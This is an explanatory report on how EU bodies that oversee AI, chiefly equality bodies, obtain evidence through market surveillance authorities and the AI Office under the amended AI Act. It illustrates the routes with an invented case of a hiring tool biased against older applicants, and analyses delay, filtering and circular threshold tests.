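# When AI overseers must get their evidence through another agency

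## What does it mean for one regulator to depend on another for evidence?

Many public bodies that police the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) have no power to demand evidence from the companies and agencies that build or run it. They must ask another authority that holds the evidence or can obtain it. For example, an equality body, a public agency that combats discrimination and helps its victims, may have to ask a product regulator for the test results of a hiring program. This became the standard route under the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI systems, when lawmakers amended it in July 2026. Bank supervisors, privacy regulators and competition authorities have used versions of this arrangement for much longer.

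### Forty complaints about a hiring tool

In an invented case, an equality body receives forty complaints in 2028 from people over 50 who applied for jobs at the same supermarket chain. Each uploaded a CV, answered an online questionnaire and was rejected within an hour. The chain uses a screening tool that scores applicants and passes the highest scorers to a recruiter. A software company built the tool on another company's language model and sells it. The equality body has only the complaints, while the software company has the results of its pre-launch tests and the supermarket has the logs, which record every application, its score and what happened next.

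Suppose the tool does disfavour older people. It passes 30% of 8,000 applicants under 50 and 18% of 2,000 applicants over 50, and the two groups are otherwise alike. At the younger group's rate, 600 older applicants would have reached a recruiter, but only 360 did, so the tool's bias kept 240 of them from reaching one. The tool rejected 1,640 older applicants in all, and none of them can tell whether they are among those 240 or among the 1,400 a fair tool would also have rejected.

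A single rejection is therefore very weak evidence of bias. An older applicant has an 82% chance of being rejected by the biased tool and a 70% chance with a fair one, so a rejection raises the odds of bias by a factor of 82/70, or about 1.17. Forty letters add little, because people who pass don't write to equality bodies, and forty unhappy applicants would be easy to find under either tool. Comparing pass rates by age would reveal the harm. With 10,000 applications on file, chance would practically never produce a gap of 12 percentage points. Anyone with the logs could calculate the gap in an afternoon, provided the logs include ages or something that indicates them, such as graduation years.

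Discrimination by human recruiters is also easier to see across many applications than in one. Wired-Gov's *Six things to consider when using algorithms for employment decisions* describes an experiment in which German researchers sent out applications from three fictitious women with identical qualifications. Employers called back the woman with a German name 19% of the time, the woman with a Turkish name 14%, and the woman with a Turkish name and a headscarf 4%. Since even the woman with the German name got no callback about four times out of five, a real applicant in a headscarf who got no reply would have had little evidence of discrimination. The researchers could see the pattern only because they had sent all the applications.

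Software creates an earlier obstacle, because many people never learn that a program took part in the decision. *Legal Protection Against Algorithmic Discrimination in Europe* (Xenidis, 2025) makes this point about public administrations. It borrows Milano and Prunkl's term "epistemic fragmentation" to describe how automated systems deal with people one at a time, so those affected cannot compare experiences. European law tries to help claimants by requiring the defendant to prove that there was no discrimination once the claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume it. But rejected applicants lack those initial facts, and national experts report that courts sometimes set a high standard for establishing them.

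A lawsuit in California closely resembles the invented case. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WFTV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). More than 15,000 people have since joined the age claim, and three years into the case the two sides still disagree about whether the tool scored them. In November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the group, arguing that there is no evidence its AI did so, as Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software. The company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" because, it says, each customer switches the features on and configures them. If that is right,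 evidence of what the tool did to a particular applicant lies partly with Workday and partly with the employer that rejected them.

### The parties, and what each has to show

In this report, an overseer is a public body with a legal duty to detect or act on a kind of harm, whether or not it can demand evidence itself. A gatekeeper is an authority that an overseer must go through to get evidence held by a regulated organisation. In the hiring case, the equality body is an overseer and its gatekeeper is the market surveillance authority, the national authority that checks whether AI systems comply with the AI Act and can demand evidence about them.

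The same agency can be a gatekeeper in one case and an overseer in another. Some AI systems fall under the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models and certain systems built on them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Union law that made the July amendments, requires a market surveillance authority that suspects a breach by one of those systems to send the AI Office a reasoned request. The national authority, a gatekeeper for other overseers, is then an overseer that depends on the AI Office.

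The terms for the regulated parties come from the Act's legal definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work. So the software company is the provider of the hiring tool, and the supermarket is its deployer. The tool's underlying language model is a general-purpose AI model, which can perform many tasks and which other firms can build into many systems. The model's maker is also a provider, and may know things about the model's behaviour that the software company doesn't.

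The equality body needs different evidence for different parts of its job. To detect the harm, it needs the pass rates by age, or something close to them. To prove a breach, it needs much more. The supermarket may answer that the tool rejects people who cannot work nights, and that older applicants more often say they can't. European equality law permits a neutral rule with unequal effects if it serves a legitimate aim by proportionate means. The equality body would then have to find out what the tool weighs, whether the gap persists among applicants with the same availability, and whether a setting that disadvantaged older applicants less would have met the supermarket's needs as well.

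To punish a violation, a regulator needs the legal power to do so and often evidence that will survive an appeal. Equality bodies differ in their powers. Capellà Ricart (2024), in *The role of European equality bodies to address algorithmic discrimination*, argues that they look best placed to protect people because they may be able to obtain information, issue binding decisions and go to court in their own name. Xenidis cautions that only some can bring a case without an identified victim, and that such powers need strong information rights to work. That seems right, because even a body with every power to punish can't open a case about a pattern it never sees. Counting its fines will not show what it missed.

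### Five ways to reach the evidence

Laws connect overseers to evidence in five main ways. In the hiring case they would work like this:

- Direct access: the equality body writes to the software company and the supermarket, and both must answer without any other agency's agreement. Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman can send mandatory requests of this kind to public administrations, as Xenidis notes.
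- Direct access with notice to another agency: the equality body writes to the same two companies and tells the market surveillance authority about it. The AI Office has this arrangement for inspections, which it must announce to the national authority but can carry out without its consent.
- Routed access: the equality body has a right to the evidence but must exercise it through the market surveillance authority, which hands over what it has and asks the companies for the rest. Article 77 of the AI Act, as amended, gives this right to fundamental rights bodies, meaning the equality bodies, human rights institutions, data protection authorities and similar bodies that each member state lists.
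- Backup access: the equality body starts with one kind of evidence and can get a stronger kind only if it passes a threshold test, which is whatever an overseer must show before its request succeeds. The European Commission's *Article 77* page gives an example, in which a fundamental rights body can ask for technical testing of a high-risk system if the documents are insufficient to establish whether a breach occurred.
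- A shared store: companies or agencies deposit evidence in one place, and several overseers consult it. The EU database of high-risk AI systems is a store of this kind, though parts of it are closed to most of them.

Real overseers are usually subject to several of these at once. The July amendments did not change any power that a fundamental rights body has under other European or national law to question companies directly. The equality body might therefore be able to use its own country's discrimination law to compel the supermarket to answer questions, but still depend on the market surveillance authority for the software company's technical file.

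Whenever evidence passes through a second agency, it also involves onward sharing, which is the transfer of evidence from the agency that obtained it to another, with any limits on its use. Those limits can matter as much as access. For instance, the AI Office may use what it collects with its new investigative powers only for the purposes of the AI Act, which is separate from discrimination law.

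### What counts as evidence

A right to "evidence" may reach some of the following and leave out the rest. How much each kind reveals is a separate matter.

| Kind of evidence | What it is | In the hiring case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registers | Lists of which AI systems exist, who supplies them and sometimes who uses them | An entry for the tool and its stated purpose |
| Technical documents | The provider's written account of the design, the training data, the tests and the known limits | The software company's file on the tool |
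| Incident reports | Notices to an authority after a serious failure or a breach of rights | A report that the tool discriminates, if somebody has noticed |
| Logs | Automatic records of what the system did in use | Each application, score and outcome |
| Test data | The examples on which the provider tried the system, with the results | Pass rates on sample CVs, perhaps by age |
| Live queries | Inputs that an overseer feeds into the working system to see what comes out | Pairs of CVs that differ only in the graduation year |
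| Source code | The instructions that make up the program | The rule that turns a score into a rejection |
| Staff interviews | Questions to the people who built, bought or run the system | Why the supermarket set the cut-off where it did |

Registers come first in the table because an overseer can't request the logs of a system it doesn't know exists. According to Xenidis, equality bodies often learn of suspect systems from journalists, specialist campaign groups or informal networks. Incident reports are somewhat circular for discrimination. The Act counts a breach of the laws that protect fundamental rights as a serious incident, so a provider has nothing to report until someone has recognised the breach.

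Outsiders have tried to get some of this evidence without legal powers. For Upturn's *Essential Work*, researchers applied online for hourly jobs at 15 large employers around Washington, D.C. They saw every step an applicant sees, including the screening questions and personality tests, but not how the employers ranked or scored anybody. In France, campaigners filed a freedom of information request about the system that scores family-benefit recipients for risk. The welfare agency gave them source code only for earlier versions and blacked out parts of the lists of variables.

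The evidence that the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC) would look for on discrimination includes where the data came from, how representative they are, what monitoring after launch found, and how error rates differ between protected groups, according to its letter to the Irish government, *Observations on the draft revised Interpretative Note* (2025). A deployer may have none of this. *Fairness, bias and discrimination*, by the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, advises employers to find out about a recruitment tool's training data, any bias in it and any fairness testing. An employer that never asked will have little to give an overseer beyond its own logs.

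### Why states divide the work, and why one contact point appeals

The agency that receives complaints often can't open the files itself, though that would be simpler. One reason is that the agencies have different expertise. Market surveillance authorities grew out of product regulation and know about technical files and testing, while equality bodies know discrimination law and hear from the people it protects. The Council of Europe's *European policy guidelines on AI* therefore expect equality bodies to take complaints from the public and to supply market surveillance authorities with expertise on equality.

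Independence is another reason. Equality bodies and data protection authorities investigate governments as well as companies, and a body that may have to challenge a ministry's welfare algorithm should not take instructions from that ministry. Each agency also has only the powers that its own statute gives it, and lawmakers wrote most of those statutes before AI hiring tools existed. A single AI regulator would have to learn employment law, banking, medicine and policing, and governments would still need the existing agencies for harms that involve no AI.

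But dividing oversight among agencies burdens companies. Ireland has designated nine bodies under Article 77, so a software company could in principle get nine requests about one tool, each with its own format and deadline. Every copy of the technical file it sends out is another chance for a trade secret to leak. A single point of contact would spare the company most of this. Governments also like the idea because few people can read a technical file, and it is cheaper to put them in one office. They also want the law interpreted consistently, and the European Union's amending regulation opens with the aim of avoiding "overlaps, inconsistent interpretations or divergent enforcement".

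IHREC accepts part of this. In its letter, it warns of duplicate requests, and of delay when a problem involves several bodies and each waits for another. It recommends a single national gateway for notifications and cooperation, but opposes making the market surveillance authority a "gatekeeper for all access", arguing that this would cause delay and filtering. The two positions are compatible. An overseer can't get an answer unless the gatekeeper cooperates, whereas a contact point can log a request, check whether another agency already has the documents and send the request on without any say over whether the overseer gets an answer.

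## Who can obtain evidence about an AI system under the EU AI Act?

Under the AI Act, market surveillance authorities and the AI Office can demand evidence from the companies that build AI systems. Most other public bodies have to request it through one of these regulators. Article 77 is the main rule for fundamental rights bodies. As adopted in 2024, it let these bodies request documents as long as they told the market surveillance authority. Since July 2026, they have had to send the request to that authority instead. The new route is largely untested because the duties that will generate most of the evidence don't start until 2 December 2027.

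### Article 77 before and after the amendment

*Article 77. Powers of Authorities Protecting Fundamental Rights*, a legal commentary by Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler, quotes the article's 2024 wording. That wording gave a fundamental rights body access to any documentation that companies create or maintain under the Act, if the body needed it for its work and the matter concerned a high-risk use listed in Annex III. Those uses include hiring, credit scoring, welfare benefits, policing and migration. When the Commission first issued guidance on the article, Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *European Commission clarifies fundamental rights supervisors' role under EU's AI Act* that these bodies would have "significant investigative powers".

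The 2024 wording did not specify who should receive a request. It required the body making a request to inform the market surveillance authority, which would make little sense if the authority had received the request itself. The natural reading is therefore that an equality body could write directly to the software company or the supermarket. IHREC wanted official guidance to confirm that bodies could do this where their national powers allow it. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before Article 77 was due to apply, so the 2024 version never took effect and no court had a chance to settle the question.

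The market surveillance authority, which now receives the request, must grant access "without undue delay". Access still depends on the fundamental rights body needing the material for its mandate. Article 77 does not specify who judges that need, so a cautious authority could ask the body for reasons or refuse the request.

The new version is wider in two respects. First, it covers "information or documentation", where the old one covered only documentation. This matters most for logs. The supermarket's lawyers could have argued that a file of 10,000 applicants' scores is not documentation, but it is hard to argue that it isn't information. Second, the equality body can insist on a machine-readable format, so it should get a spreadsheet it can sort by age rather than scanned pages.

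The right is also no longer limited to Annex III uses, a change IHREC welcomed, but the practical gain may be small. Annex III covers the pricing of life and health insurance, for example, but not car insurance. An equality body that suspected a car insurer's pricing program of ethnic bias could not have requested evidence under the 2024 text. It now can, but the right covers only material that exists because of the AI Act. The Act does not require a technical file for a program outside the high-risk categories, and the market surveillance authority may therefore have nothing to give.

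Lawmakers left the provision on technical testing unchanged. Holistic AI's *Powers of Authorities Protecting Fundamental Rights and Cooperation with Market Surveillance Authorities* shows that testing remains available only for high-risk systems.

### Which bodies can still question companies themselves

Recital 36 of the European Union's amending regulation, part of the preamble that helps courts interpret the regulation, confirms that fundamental rights bodies keep their direct powers under other laws. How useful those powers are varies from body to body.

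Data protection authorities keep the most power to obtain evidence themselves. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets them order organisations that process personal data to supply information the authorities need for their tasks. A data protection authority could demand the supermarket's logs without asking any other agency. But it would be doing so to enforce data protection law, and might not be free to pass the logs to the equality body.

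Equality bodies' powers vary more. A 2024 directive requires member states to give these bodies effective access to the information they need to establish whether discrimination has occurred, and it covers age discrimination at work. States had until June 2026 to write it into national law. An equality body with a strong national version of this power can question the supermarket. It is less clear whether it can also question the software company, which employs none of the people concerned.

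Ombudsmen have few powers of their own to get evidence from private companies. Digital Austria's *Artificial Intelligence* lists the Austrian Ombudsman Board among the bodies that can use Article 77, but the Board's ordinary work is to check public administration. The 2024 text might have been the only way for such a body to compel a software company to produce documents. The amendment therefore most affects the bodies with the fewest other powers, and will hardly affect a data protection authority.

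### What the gatekeeper can demand

The market surveillance authority can see far more than the bodies that depend on it. The July amendments did not change the articles that contain its main powers over AI companies. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows these articles alongside the changes. Article 74(12) gives the authority full access to a provider's documentation and to the data sets used to train, validate and test a high-risk system. Article 74(13) also gives it access to the source code, but only if it makes a reasoned request and meets two conditions. It must need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and tests and audits based on the provider's data and documentation must have failed to settle the question.

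Fundamental rights bodies cannot demand documents, data sets or source code from a provider under these powers, so they need the market surveillance authority to do it for them. They have a reasonable case for documents and data sets, since Article 77 now obliges the authority to request material from the provider where necessary. Their case for source code is weak, because Article 74(13) allows access only to assess compliance with the AI Act, and an equality body wants to know whether a tool breaks discrimination law.

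There may be some evidence of bias that no one can obtain. To check a tool for ethnic bias, a provider may need data on applicants' ethnicity, which the GDPR treats as a special category. The AI Act permits this in exceptional cases, but the provider must not give other parties access to the data and must delete them once it has corrected the bias. The provider can keep its test results, but an overseer that doubts them could not rerun the test on the same data. The equality body in the hiring case avoids this problem because age is not a special category.

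Article 78 also requires authorities to protect confidential information such as trade secrets and source code, to request only the data they strictly need and to delete data they no longer need. A fundamental rights body that receives documents has the same duty of confidentiality, which may restrict what it can publish.

The rules are strictest for police and migration systems. When a police force develops its own high-risk system, the technical file stays on police premises, and only security-cleared staff of the market surveillance authority may read it. Fundamental rights bodies also can't open the restricted sections of the EU database, and IHREC has asked that they at least get summaries or redacted extracts. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights and human rights groups, warns that indirect access will be a particular problem for bodies that monitor police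 and migration authorities. The secrecy rules make that plausible, since a human rights institution would have to request the file through a market surveillance authority whose own access is restricted.

### When the evidence will exist

Article 77 is of little use until companies have files to hand over. The duties to document, test and log Annex III systems begin on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than lawmakers first planned.

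Many tools will be exempt from these duties even then. The Act will apply to a high-risk system that was already on the market only if its design changes significantly after that date. The exemption covers every copy of the same type and model, so a company that sells a hiring tool to one customer in November 2027 can keep selling that version to others for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. EDRi points out that the exemption rewards companies for launching early. Hiring software changes often, so the exemption may not last long for any one product, but a company could still contest whether an update was significant before handing anything over.

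States are also behind schedule. They had to publish their lists of fundamental rights bodies by November 2024 and designate their market surveillance authorities by August 2025. It is unclear how many have done so, but lawmakers cited the delay in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. An equality body in a state with no market surveillance authority has nowhere to send its request.

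### A hiring tool built on another firm's model

Suppose the tool in the previous section's hiring case first went on sale in January 2028, so the Act applies to it in full. The software company built the tool on another firm's language model. Both the software company and the supermarket are in the equality body's country.

The equality body asks the market surveillance authority for the supermarket's logs and the software company's technical file. The authority may have neither, because a provider does not have to submit its file when it launches a hiring tool. It must then request them from the two companies. Article 77 sets no fixed deadline for these steps. A delay is more likely to result in the loss of the logs than the file, because the supermarket may delete logs after six months unless another law requires it to keep them longer, while the software company must keep the file for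 ten years.

Suppose the logs arrive and the equality body detects the harm by finding the gap in pass rates. The supermarket attributes the gap to night-shift availability, but the technical file does not show how much weight the tool gives to availability. The equality body can then make a reasoned request for testing, which the authority must organise with the body's close involvement and "within a reasonable time".

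According to IHREC, draft guidance from late 2025 would have judged what counts as a reasonable time by the urgency and complexity of the case and the authority's capacity, so an understaffed authority could take longer than a well-staffed one and still comply. IHREC asked for maximum time limits. It also argued that documents a body cannot understand should count as insufficient and therefore be grounds for testing.

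The tests might suggest that the fault lies in the underlying language model, which marks down older graduation years regardless of the software company's instructions. The market surveillance authority must first try to get information about the model for itself. If it fails, and cannot finish its investigation without the information, Article 75(3) lets it send a reasoned request to the AI Office, which must reply within 30 days. The AI Office chooses what to supply based on whether the information helps to show that the hiring tool breaches the AI Act. The equality body cannot make this request, and the AI Office might not select the information that the equality body needs for an age discrimination claim.

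Obtaining evidence is harder if the software company is in another member state. IHREC notes that Article 77 contains no cross-border procedure for fundamental rights bodies. The market surveillance authority in the equality body's own country would probably have to ask its counterpart abroad for help, so the equality body would depend on two authorities to get the file.

### The same tool from the model's own developer

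Now suppose that the language model's developer made the hiring tool itself. The AI Office is then solely responsible for supervising the provider under Article 75(1). The same applies if two companies in one corporate group made the model and the tool. National authorities still supervise some systems of this kind, including systems for critical infrastructure, the administration of justice and banks' financial services, but not hiring tools. The supermarket remains under national supervision because it is an independent customer.

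The equality body can still request the supermarket's logs through the national authority, but it is less certain whom it should ask for the provider's technical file and test data. The amending regulation gives the AI Office the role of a market surveillance authority for these systems, so the equality body could argue that the AI Office is the "relevant" authority under Article 77 and write to it directly. That is probably the better reading, since the right to request these documents would otherwise lapse whenever a model's developer also sold the finished tool.

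Article 77 does not mention the AI Office, and Article 75a allows the AI Office to use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act. The AI Office can therefore share that evidence with an equality body only if helping the body under Article 77 is one of those purposes. Otherwise, the AI Office could hold proof of discrimination that it is not allowed to share with the body responsible for acting on it.

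Alternatively, the national authority can ask the AI Office to take up the case. Under Article 75(2a), the authority needs "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect a breach of the Act. It must name the company, describe the facts, identify the provisions at issue and send the request through its country's single point of contact. Article 75a also lets the authority ask for an assessment when it only has "reason to suspect" non-compliance, but sets no deadline for an answer. Lawmakers seem to have left two thresholds for much the same request.

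The AI Office has up to four months to announce that it will act or explain why it won't. The investigation that follows has no deadline. The national contact point is told about major developments and the outcome, but receives no confidential information. Meanwhile, the supermarket may have to keep its logs for only six months. The AI Office can order the companies it supervises to retain data, but an independent supermarket is not one of them, so the national authority would have to secure the logs.

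The threshold looks circular, because the national authority needs evidence of a breach before the AI Office will look for any. In this case the logs would solve the problem, because the authority can still get them from the supermarket and the gap in pass rates is a good reason for suspicion. The AI Act doesn't forbid unequal pass rates as such, so the authority would have to connect the gap to a breach of the Act, perhaps by alleging that the provider failed in its duty to check its data for bias.

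That solution fails if the model's developer uses the tool to hire its own staff. The AI Office then supervises the company as both provider and deployer, so the national authority has no independent source of logs.

The AI Office also supervises AI tools built into very large online platforms, such as a big professional networking site, whoever made the underlying model. The Commission supervises the platforms themselves under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to recital 32 of the amending regulation, officials may use information gathered while enforcing one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. A company under investigation can therefore stop one part of the Commission from using evidence that another part already has.

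### Evidence that travels without a request

Some information must reach overseers even if they don't know to ask for it. Under Article 26(5), a deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider first and then the market surveillance authority. If the incident is a breach of fundamental rights law, Article 73(7) requires the authority to inform the fundamental rights bodies but sets no deadline.

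Providers of systems under the AI Office report to that office, which must "promptly" inform the national authority where the provider or its legal representative is based. If a model developer has its European base in Ireland and its tool rejects applicants in Spain, the AI Office notifies the Irish authority. The duty to inform fundamental rights bodies also applies to the AI Office, with any necessary changes, but the regulation does not settle whether the office should inform Irish or Spanish bodies first, or whether it should inform both.

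Market surveillance authorities give other agencies information they think might interest them. Competition authorities receive it in an annual report under Article 74(2). The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, should receive relevant findings about banks "without delay" under Article 74(7). Neither provision gives the recipient a right to ask for more.

The scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, can ask the Commission to obtain information about a general-purpose AI model from the model's provider. Article 91(3) requires the panel to substantiate its request, and the Commission may decline it.

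Only two of the links below have a deadline in days or months for answering a particular request.

| Article | Who gets what | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 77(1a) | A fundamental rights body gets documents or information from the market surveillance authority | None in days; "without undue delay" |
| 77(3) | A fundamental rights body gets a technical test of a high-risk system | None in days; "a reasonable time" |
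| 73(7) | Fundamental rights bodies get notice of an incident that breaches rights | None |
| 75(1a) | The provider's home authority gets incident information from the AI Office | None in days; "promptly" |
| 75(2a) | A national contact point learns whether the AI Office will act | Four months; none for the outcome |
| 75(3) | A market surveillance authority gets information about a general-purpose AI model | 30 days |
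| 91(3) | The scientific panel gets information about a model, if the Commission agrees to ask | None |
| 74(2) | Competition authorities get findings of possible interest | Once a year |
| 74(7) | The European Central Bank gets findings about banks | None in days; "without delay" |

### The dispute over the amendment

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal that led to the amendments, estimated that the whole package would save €297 million to €433 million. The Commission called its amendments technical and did not carry out an impact assessment. It expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights, reasoning that the same systems would face the same substantive requirements.

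That reasoning leaves out detection, since the amendment changes how the body that receives the complaints can find out about bias.

Lawmakers gave more specific reasons in the final regulation. In Recital 36, they present the change to Article 77 as a way to strengthen cooperation and clarify the article's scope. They centralised supervision in the AI Office for coherence and because systems linked to general-purpose models reach so many people. There is a sensible case for centralising, since the AI Office already supervises the models and 27 national authorities would struggle to investigate the same developer separately. The Commission estimated that the work would require 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom it could redeploy.

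Equality bodies and human rights institutions opposed the new route before lawmakers agreed on it. Their European networks, Equinet and ENNHRI, represent more than 60 national authorities. The Dutch human rights institute, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, sent the networks' joint statement to the Dutch senate with its *Inbreng College op mondeling overleg Omnibus Digitaal en Omnibus AI* (2026). Like IHREC, the networks predicted delay and filtering. They also expected fundamental rights bodies to become dependent on whether the agency controlling access was able and willing to act. They warned of a conflict with the 2024 directive on equality bodies and with the Paris Principles, the United Nations standards for human rights institutions, which call for free access to documents.

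The EU's data protection bodies took a middle position. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. In a joint opinion of January 2026, summarised in a press release (EDPB and EDPS, 2026), they supported a central contact point but wanted market surveillance authorities to have only an administrative role, passing requests to companies and sending back the answers.

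According to DLA Piper's *Navigating Simplification Without Sacrificing Safeguards* (2026), the opinion would have barred those authorities from assessing whether a request was necessary or proportionate. The EDPB and EDPS also doubted that national authorities could act if the AI Office was slow or unwilling. Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI* reports their concern that a duty to cooperate might not protect national authorities' ability to act independently.

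The critics got part of what they wanted. The final Article 77 protects the bodies' other powers and requires access without undue delay, and the AI Office has a four-month limit for a first answer. Lawmakers also rejected the Commission's plan to stop registering systems that providers judge not to be high-risk despite their use in an Annex III area. But the entries no longer have to list the countries where such a system is on sale or summarise the provider's reasons for the exemption, so an equality body that wants to challenge an exemption will have to ask for those reasons.

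The objection about the equality directive is now much weaker, because Article 77 no longer prevents a state from giving its equality body direct access. A state that fails to do so is answerable under the directive, whatever the AI Act provides. EDRi accepts that this is better than blocking direct powers, but still objects that the AI Act itself should have provided them.

The worry about filtering is harder to dismiss, because lawmakers did not adopt the data protection bodies' advice against letting the market surveillance authority assess necessity. Access remains "subject to the conditions specified in this Article", a phrase that Equinet and ENNHRI had criticised as uncertain. One condition is that the body needs the material, so an authority that takes a strict view of need could refuse the equality body's request for the supermarket's logs. Article 77 provides no appeal, so the equality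 body would have to seek a remedy in its national courts.

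## How does an intermediary change what an overseer detects?

A gatekeeper can make an overseer miss harm by refusing its request, answering late or leaving out the document that mattered. It can also help the overseer find harm it would have missed alone, because the gatekeeper may have engineers who can read a file and may hold similar files to compare it with. Whether the help outweighs the losses depends largely on how much the overseer could have worked out from the evidence without help.

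### Refusal, delay and filtering

If the market surveillance authority in the hiring case decides that the equality body doesn't need the supermarket's logs, the equality body has only the forty complaints and no pass rates. A refusal can also affect other cases. Staff who expect to be refused stop asking, so an intermediary's refusal rate can fall while access gets worse.

Some gatekeepers refuse to share evidence because they think the law requires it. *Share and Share Alike* (Sales, 2010) describes the "wall" that the US Department of Justice built between the FBI's intelligence officials and criminal investigators. A 1978 law allowed wiretaps on relatively easy terms if their purpose was to gather foreign intelligence. To stay within that limit, the department wrote internal guidelines that effectively barred the two groups from exchanging data. The wall largely stood until Congress changed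 the law in 2001. The AI Office is allowed to use some of its evidence only for the purposes of the AI Act, and a cautious reading of that rule could have a similar effect.

Delay allows the harm to continue. If the supermarket's 10,000 applications came in over one year, its tool wrongly turned away 20 older applicants a month. Delay also changes what evidence the overseer can find. When a company deletes logs after six months, it deletes the complainants' own records first. The overseer could still find the gap in pass rates in newer logs, unless the software company has updated the tool in the meantime.

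Filtering is harder to notice because the overseer does get an answer. Suppose the equality body requests everything in the technical file that concerns age. An engineer at the market surveillance authority finds that the tool doesn't use applicants' ages. The engineer sends some accuracy tests but leaves out the list of input fields, which includes graduation year, because graduation year looks like education data. A discrimination lawyer would have recognized that graduation year indicates age, but the equality body could not ask for a field that nobody had mentioned.

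Nobody in this example acted in bad faith. *Why organizations fail* (Garicano and Rayo, 2015) separates failures in which people cannot make themselves understood from failures in which they don't want to cooperate. A meeting between the engineer and the lawyer might solve a problem of understanding, but it would do little if they didn't want to cooperate.

### Conflicting incentives

People tend to put their effort into work that their superiors can easily measure and reward. Garicano and Rayo give the example of an FBI field agent who must choose between solving assigned cases and working with colleagues to find patterns that might prevent a terrorist attack. The FBI's decentralised structure suited the casework, but they argue that it contributed crucially to the intelligence failure before the attacks of 11 September 2001. They warn that hindsight can make a failure look predictable,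 and they treat their cases as parables rather than direct evidence of causes. The same could happen at a market surveillance authority, where an inspector whose manager counts completed inspections would have little reason to spend a week on another agency's request.

Sales attributes more of the problem to rivalry, arguing that intelligence agencies want influence over senior policymakers and freedom from interference. Sharing threatens both, since another agency may take the credit or take over the operation. In 2001 the CIA failed to alert other agencies that an al-Qaeda member, later one of the hijackers, had entered the United States. Sales calls these conclusions tentative because so much about intelligence sharing is secret.

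Market surveillance authorities and equality bodies don't compete in this way, so that part of the theory may not carry over. Sales's point about careers probably does. Officials usually risk more by sharing than they stand to gain, and an FBI supervisor warned in the 1990s that sharing could be a "career stopper". An official who sends out a file that leaks a trade secret will be blamed, but if the official keeps the file and the bias goes undetected, nobody will know there was a mistake. An authority that inspected the same tool a year earlier and found nothing wrong has another reason to hesitate.

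*Cooperation in International Banking Supervision* (Holthausen and Rønde, 2004) models this problem for banks. National supervisors decide whether to close a bank that operates in several countries. Each cares only about its own country and tells the other what it knows in messages that the other cannot verify ("cheap talk"). A supervisor whose country would lose from a closure has a reason to make the bank sound healthy, so the other supervisor discounts even an honest reassurance. The supervisors can achieve the best closure policy only if their interests align perfectly. In Rønde and Holthausen's later version of the paper, the supervisors close some banks that should stay open and leave open some that should close.

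This model fits a gatekeeper's statement that it "found nothing relevant", which an equality body cannot check. It fits the logs less well, because anyone who has them can recalculate the pass rates. An overseer with a right to original records is therefore less exposed to the gatekeeper's incentives than one that receives a summary.

An intermediary that must forward everything it finds can still limit what an overseer detects by looking less hard. *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union* (Carletti, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2017) models a central supervisor that makes all the decisions but relies on local supervisors to inspect banks. The local supervisors must pass on whatever they learn, but they choose how hard to look, and they are less willing than the central supervisor to intervene. If this difference in willingness is small, local supervisors work harder, because the central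 supervisor's tougher standards lead more banks to give up on complying, which leaves more risky banks to catch. If the difference is large, they inspect less, because their findings would lead to interventions they don't want. Banks can then end up riskier despite the tougher standards.

A market surveillance authority that regards discrimination as a matter for employment lawyers could likewise forward every document it has and never ask the software company for test results broken down by age.

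Cooperation may also weaken when overseers need it most. *Cross border banking supervision*, a World Bank paper, argues that conflicts between a bank's home and host supervisors escalate as the bank's health worsens. Still, Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner (2022), in *The Economics of Supranational Bank Supervision*, studied cooperation agreements involving 93 countries and found that cooperation generally made banks more stable, especially smaller global banks. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) also reports benefits, though not necessarily for the largest banks. So imperfectly aligned agencies can still help each other. But bank stability is only an indirect measure of detection, and these findings compare more cooperation with less, rather than getting evidence through another agency with getting it directly.

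### Circular threshold tests

A threshold test is circular if the overseer can pass it only by already having the kind of evidence it is requesting. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how this can happen. Suppose 2% of hiring tools are seriously biased against older applicants. The equality body receives a complaint about one tool, and such a complaint is ten times as likely to arise if the tool is biased as if it is fair. This factor of ten is the complaint's likelihood ratio.

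The odds of bias start at 2 to 98. The complaint multiplies them by ten, which makes them 20 to 98, a probability of 17%. If the gatekeeper requires at least 30%, it refuses the request. Yet the technical file might have contained a test result with a likelihood ratio of 20, which would have raised the odds to 400 to 98, a probability of 80%.

To reach 30% without the file, the equality body would need a complaint that was slightly stronger evidence than the file it wanted, with a likelihood ratio of 21.

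Not every file would contain an incriminating result. Suppose one appears in the files of 80% of biased tools and 4% of fair ones, which gives the ratio of 20. Out of 100 complaints of this strength, about 17 concern biased tools. If the gatekeeper granted all 100 requests, the equality body would find the incriminating result for about 14 of those tools, and also for about 3 fair ones. With a 30% bar, the gatekeeper refuses all 100 requests and the equality body finds none. The bar saves the work of supplying and reading 100 files, but that seems too little to justify missing 14 biased tools if each file takes a few days. The bar could be reasonable for requests that take much more work, such as a full technical test.

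A likelihood ratio of ten is also high for a complaint about a hiring tool. An applicant might reach that ratio by submitting the same CV twice with different graduation years and getting different results. One ordinary rejection in the supermarket case had a ratio of only 1.17. A circular test therefore does more damage where harm is spread thinly over many people than where a single dramatic failure provides strong evidence from the start.

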